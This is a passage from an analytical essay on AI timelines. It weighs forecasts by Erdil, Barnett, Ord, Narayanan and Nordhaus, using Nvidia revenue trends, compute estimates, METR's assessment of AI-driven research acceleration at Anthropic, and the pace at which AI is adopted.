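Someone who puts m at 75 years, in the middle of the range from fifty to a hundred, should then divide the probability like this:

| When someone has the idea | Probability |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 9% |
| In 10 to 50 years | 28% |
| In 50 to 100 years | 23% |
| After more than 100 years | 40% |

Less than a quarter of the probability falls between fifty and a hundred years, and more than a third falls earlier. A missing discovery makes the date very uncertain, but not necessarily late.

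A late date for strong AI requires further assumptions, such as that several ideas are missing and researchers must find them one after another. With three ideas that take 25 years each on average, the chance of finishing in fifty to a hundred years rises to 44%, and the chance of finishing sooner falls to 32%. But nobody knows how many ideas are missing or how long each will take. Researchers might find them in parallel, or one might already be in print without anyone having noticed its importance. Karpathy says he has seen two or three upheavals in AI in about 15 years. At that rate, the next one would probably come within a decade, and it might be enough.

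Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, also recommends a wide spread, but because well-informed people disagree so much. Ord's own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for early dates, gives a 10% chance that AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive after 2050, though his median is 2030.

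LeCun's forecast is less specific than his criticism. He said in April 2026 that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, but would not have reached it. If he is right, strong AI will not arrive before 2031, but it could still arrive in 2040 or 2100.

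## Could automating human work take decades even if AI keeps improving?

Even if AI research needs no further discovery, people might still do most of the world's work for decades. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, thought this more likely than not. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he estimated that the full automation of remote work, meaning jobs people can do from home, was about 20 years away, with around a 30% chance of it happening within ten years.

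### Three ways to extend a curve

No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, so Erdil looked for a trend in money instead. He first estimated what remote work costs worldwide. US workers receive about 60% of the country's GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so the worldwide figure would be about $30 trillion if such jobs were as common everywhere. They are less common in most countries, so he settled on $20 trillion.

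Erdil then asked when the revenue of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, would reach that amount. At a constant growth rate, it would take seven or eight years. But he wrote that Nvidia's annualised revenue (a quarter's revenue times four) had risen in a straight line since early 2023, by about $20 billion each quarter. If it kept rising by $80 billion a year, it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion. Erdil thought that was far too pessimistic, but he took the straight line as a sign that growth would slow.

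His precedent was the internet. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Then the dotcom boom ended, and by his count revenue has doubled at most twice since, after inflation. For AI he expected something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. In early 2025 Nvidia was about seven doublings short of $20 trillion. If the first takes a year, all seven take

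1 + 1/0.7 + 1/0.7² + … + 1/0.7⁶ ≈ 26 years,

a little longer than his median. Erdil wrote that the exact figure of 30% hardly matters, because any slowdown leads to a wait of several decades. On this calculation he was wrong about that, since a fall of 15% per doubling gives only 12 years.

### What Nvidia has earned since

Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026 and $115.8 billion in the next quarter, compared with $57.0 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. The latest quarterly increase is $78 billion in annualised terms, almost four times the rate Erdil described. Annualised revenue would have risen from $228 billion to $308 billion over the year if it had grown linearly at his rate, but it rose to $463 billion.

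The table repeats his calculation from the new figures.

| Growth of Nvidia's revenue | Wait for $20 trillion, from April 2025 | Wait from October 2026 | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 7–8 years | 5 years | 2032 |
| Rate falls 30% with each doubling | 26 years | 14 years | 2041 |
| Straight line | 250 years | 62 years | 2089 |

The first date has hardly moved because revenue has kept doubling about once a year. The other two dates are now much closer. Only the straight-line projection now gives a wait of fifty to a hundred years, and revenue has not grown in a straight line.

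Erdil had already made a similar mistake about AI companies' revenue. Around the time of his essay, he debated timelines on a podcast with Barnett, his colleague at Epoch AI. He recalled thinking in November 2023 that in ten years the leading AI companies might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year. By 2025 he expected them to do so in 2028 or 2029, and he considered this faster growth more informative than any advance in mathematics or programming.

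Growth could still slow sharply, though Nvidia evidently doesn't expect it to. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that the company has committed to $390 billion of future supplies and capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier. But suppliers can misjudge a boom. In 2001 the network equipment maker Cisco wrote off about $2 billion of stock it had ordered to meet demand that never came.

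When Sharmake reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that Nvidia's revenue measures the resources going into AI, not the work coming out. A company that buys chips adds the same amount to that revenue whether it automates its accounts department or gets nothing useful from them. Another comment in the thread attributed the fast growth to chip factories switching from other customers to AI companies, and predicted that the fast growth would end between 2027 and 2033.

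The $20 trillion threshold may instead be too high, because it is based on the assumption that companies will pay as much for chips as they now pay all their remote workers. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the wages, $2 trillion would be enough, and Nvidia is only about two doublings away from that.

### Enough computers to replace everyone

Erdil reached a similar date by estimating when the world will have enough computing power. If price trends continue, a dollar spent on chips in 2045 will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. He supposed that the world would spend $10 trillion a year on them, which he called generous. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the chips could do

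(3 × 10²⁰ × 10¹³) / (3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 10²⁶ operations a second.

Carlsmith's central estimate is 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain, which would make that roughly ten times the computing power of all human brains combined. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could do about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, equivalent to four million brains.

This calculation assumes that an AI worker will at first need at least as much computation as the person it replaces. Erdil based that assumption on Moravec's paradox. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, which we did not evolve to do, but only about a thousand times faster at translation. At tasks such as researching a question online and writing a report, he put the advantage at less than tenfold. He expected the advantage to keep shrinking as AI took over work that brains do well. He also noted that AI companies earned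 only about $10,000 a year per top-end chip, roughly the world's output per person, and that this revenue per chip had not risen since ChatGPT appeared.

Computing power has grown faster than Erdil's date requires. According to 80,000 Hours, Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would grow from its level at the end of 2024 to match all human brains in about 2031. This growth depends on spending that cannot keep rising for long, but the target may also be too high, because Erdil counted every brain on Earth, including those of children and people who are asleep. If 600 million people each do remote work for 2,000 hours a year, about 140 million of them are working at any moment. At the same rate of growth, computers would match those brains by the end of 2027.

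Even then, the chips might be used for something else, such as training new models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says the very capable AI that Anthropic forecasts might be able to do any remote job, even if there aren't enough chips to do all the jobs at once. It guesses there would be enough for more than a quarter of America's remote white-collar work.

### Can AI speed up its own development?

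People who expect AI to take over remote work within a few years usually rely on a feedback loop in which AI becomes good enough at research to improve its own software, which then does better research. Erdil doubted that this could happen without many more chips. A researcher's job is messier than writing code and interpreting results, so it may be no easier to automate than other remote work. Researchers also need data and computing power for experiments, which extra thinking cannot replace. Many important improvements also seem to work only on very large models, so nobody could find them on small ones.

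The second of these doubts is easy to express in numbers. Suppose a team spends a share s of its time thinking and programming, and the rest waiting for experiments. If AI makes the first part k times faster, the team as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k).

When s is one half, even instant thinking only doubles the pace.

Erdil conceded that these arguments were "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that, within ten years, software progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the world's stock of chips no more than doubled. Otherwise, he expected no substantial acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy.

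AI development seems to have begun accelerating, but much of the economy is not automated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks, between August and October 2026, in which METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. METR roughly estimated that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

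The figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The benchmark tasks are easy to check, and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't settle these points because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

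In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model gave a much higher number, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and had itself found that people can badly misjudge their own speed. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the abstract of a trial METR ran in 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown can't be used to judge current ones, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to be wary of the polls.

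The figures of 12 and 1.9 could both be true. If half of Anthropic's research time is spent waiting for experiments, speeding up the other half twelvefold gives an overall speed-up of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.85. The one-half share is an illustration, since nobody outside the company knows the real one. If it were right, better AI could hardly raise the pace further without more chips. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it was not confident about that.

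Forecasters drew bolder conclusions. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes an update by the AI Futures Project, which includes Lifland and Kokotajlo. The group now expects an AI that outperforms human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, and gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Zvi thinks the chance of the 2027 forecast coming true is below 50%. Earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%, about twice its author's previous estimate.

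In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. He uses OpenAI data on the research tasks its staff give to AI. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's chart or the AI Futures Project's original scenario would predict. Real tasks have unclear goals and depend on other people's work, which benchmarks mostly leave out.

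METR and Naam may both be right, because an AI that cannot yet do a long project alone can still help researchers a great deal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly writes, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that AI speeds up the company's research, and he notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. Erdil's expectation that little would accelerate before broad automation now looks wrong, though a twofold speed-up is still far short of the tenfold one he doubted.

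### Barnett's replies

Matthew Barnett agreed with Erdil that AI's economic value would come mainly from ordinary work, such as organising people and keeping things running, because such work makes up most of the economy. Both thought Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's description of a "country of geniuses" in a data centre was misleading. They disagreed about how soon AI would be able to do ordinary work.

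Erdil thought AI was improving much faster at mathematics than at carrying out plans. Anthropic's Claude had recently needed about 72 hours to get out of one cave in a Pokémon video game, even though it had read countless guides to the game and could have told a human player what to do. He explained the difference with a comparison to chess. Computers needed about 100,000 times as much computation and software progress to go from a middling club player's level to a world champion's. People vary that much at chess because evolution never selected for it. Almost everyone can put together flat-pack furniture, which suggests that evolution selected strongly for the skills involved and that they will be difficult for machines.

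Barnett had seen the same weakness when he tried to get an AI agent to do routine tasks on his computer and it kept going round in circles. But he noted that Erdil had mostly moved his dates closer. Before he knew much about AI, Erdil had thought explosive economic growth was about 200 years away, and his estimate for an AI able to do any remote job had fallen from 40 years to 30. Barnett asked why he didn't "update all the way", since someone who can predict the direction of his next change of mind should make the change now. Erdil answered that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to be sure of a bias. Barnett also argued that AI had succeeded at games, language and mathematics once researchers found the right method and enough computation for each, and that carrying out plans might be next. Erdil replied that the computation behind those successes had grown about a billionfold in a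 decade, which could not happen again soon.

Later events support Barnett. AI models can now work out unfamiliar video games and complete software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compared forecasters and found that everyone who revised their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. A shared mood could explain part of that, since several of them had moved their dates later the year before.

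Fortune reported that Erdil and Barnett were joining Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. Erdil therefore had little to gain from making automation look distant.

### From a task to a job

Erdil's forecasts in the podcast and the essay are inconsistent. In the podcast, he expected AI that could in principle do any remote job in about 30 years. In the essay, he expected AI to have taken over all remote work in about 20 years. AI must be able to do the work before it can take it over, so at least one forecast must be wrong. He may have been giving rough impressions on different days.

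Others expect AI to be capable of the work much sooner, at least for single tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on thousands of evaluations by workers, who judged AI on text-based tasks from their own kind of work. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will complete most text-based tasks with 88–97% success by 2030.

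They counted an answer as a success if it was of "minimally sufficient quality", which many clients would not pay for. A job also contains many tasks. If a project needs ten in a row and AI has a 90% chance of succeeding at each, it finishes the project without help only 35% of the time. This may partly explain why AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, as MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) reported in April.

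In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher at Epoch AI describes testing AI on his own work. He asked Claude Code, a programming agent, to rebuild an interactive web page for a complicated economic model. The page ran, but it had too many errors and missing parts for him to use. He gave a 10% chance that AI would manage this at the first attempt by the end of 2026, and 50% by late 2027. Those dates are close, but they apply to only one of the tasks in his job.

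### From ability to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI's effects will take decades even if its abilities grow quickly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates inventing new AI methods from developing products and from getting people and organisations to adopt them. Each stage has its own delays, and adoption depends on how fast companies can retrain staff, change their procedures and satisfy regulators. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, although it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Usage has surely grown since, but the gap shows that the number of users is a poor measure of how much work AI does.

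People who expect automation to take decades cite electricity as their main precedent. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts, which gained them little. The big gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations. By then engineers had put a small motor on each machine and could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

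AI could spread faster than that. A company can start using a new model over the internet in an afternoon without building anything, and the model can help redesign the procedures that slow its adoption. Competitors built entirely around AI might also replace slow companies before they adapt. But courts, hospitals and tax offices have no such competitors, and someone has to take responsibility when they make a mistake.

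Narayanan still defended the idea in a talk to machine learning researchers, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). But he said it holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. METR's report is the best public evidence so far on whether AI is beginning to do that.

### Why growth comes later still

Erdil's median estimate of the time until the economy grows by more than 5% a year, sustained for a couple of years, was about 35 years, while Barnett's was 10 to 15. For growth of 30% a year, Barnett's median was 20 years or slightly more. He was only 70–80% sure that such growth would follow even if a system as good as people at everything already existed and were cheap to run.

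A rough calculation shows why automation need not make the economy boom. About 60% of US output goes to workers, and 46% of that pays for remote work, which is about 28% of total output. If AI halved the cost of all that work, it would save about 14% of output. Spread over 20 years, this would add roughly 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, raising it from about 2% to less than 3%. The calculation leaves out new inventions and reinvestment of profits in more chips and factories. Erdil expects these to produce explosive growth eventually, but only once AI has spread through most of the economy.

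The economist William Nordhaus gives the longest estimate: according to Erdil, he still believes we may have more than 100 years left. Nordhaus studied the economic singularity, the point at which computing makes growth accelerate without limit. He argued that this depends on how easily computers can replace everything else the economy uses. If people still need land, food and haircuts that computers can't supply, those slow-growing parts hold back the whole economy, however cheap computing becomes. He looked for signs of acceleration in economic data, such as a rising share of income going to capital, and concluded that the singularity was not near.

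His data predate the current language models, and the signs he looked for would appear only after companies adopted AI on a large scale. His estimate of a century therefore applies to the economy, and is compatible with a machine that could do any intellectual work in 2030.

### From decades to a century

| Forecaster | AI can do the work | AI does the work | Growth speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | About 2055 (any remote job) | About 2045 (all remote work) | About 2060 (over 5% a year) |
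| Barnett | 2035–2040 or sooner | No date | 2035–2040 (over 5% a year) |
| Nordhaus | No date | No date | Possibly after 2125 |

All of Erdil's medians fall before 2076, but his uncertainty allows for a longer wait. He gave a 30% chance that fully automating remote work would take less than ten years, half his median. If he thought it equally likely to take more than twice his median, there would be a 30% chance that it is not done by 2065.

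His case would support a central estimate of fifty to a hundred years if adoption were slower. If AI could do every remote job in 2045, and offices then took as long to change as factories did with electricity, about forty years, AI would finish taking over the work in about 2085. But if AI could do those jobs by 2030, the same delay would end in 2070, which is too early for that estimate. So even with very slow adoption, the estimate requires AI to gain this ability fairly late.

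Physical work could also delay automation for decades. More than half of US wages go to jobs that people can't do from home, and surveyed researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation by 2116. Building the robots probably wouldn't take that long. Carmakers produce around 90 million vehicles a year, and at that rate a billion robots would take about eleven years. A delay of half a century would have to come from the difficulty of giving robots human skill, or from laws and customers that require a person to do the work.

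Neither addition changes the date of strong AI. It could arrive in 2035 even if most accounting jobs still existed in 2085.
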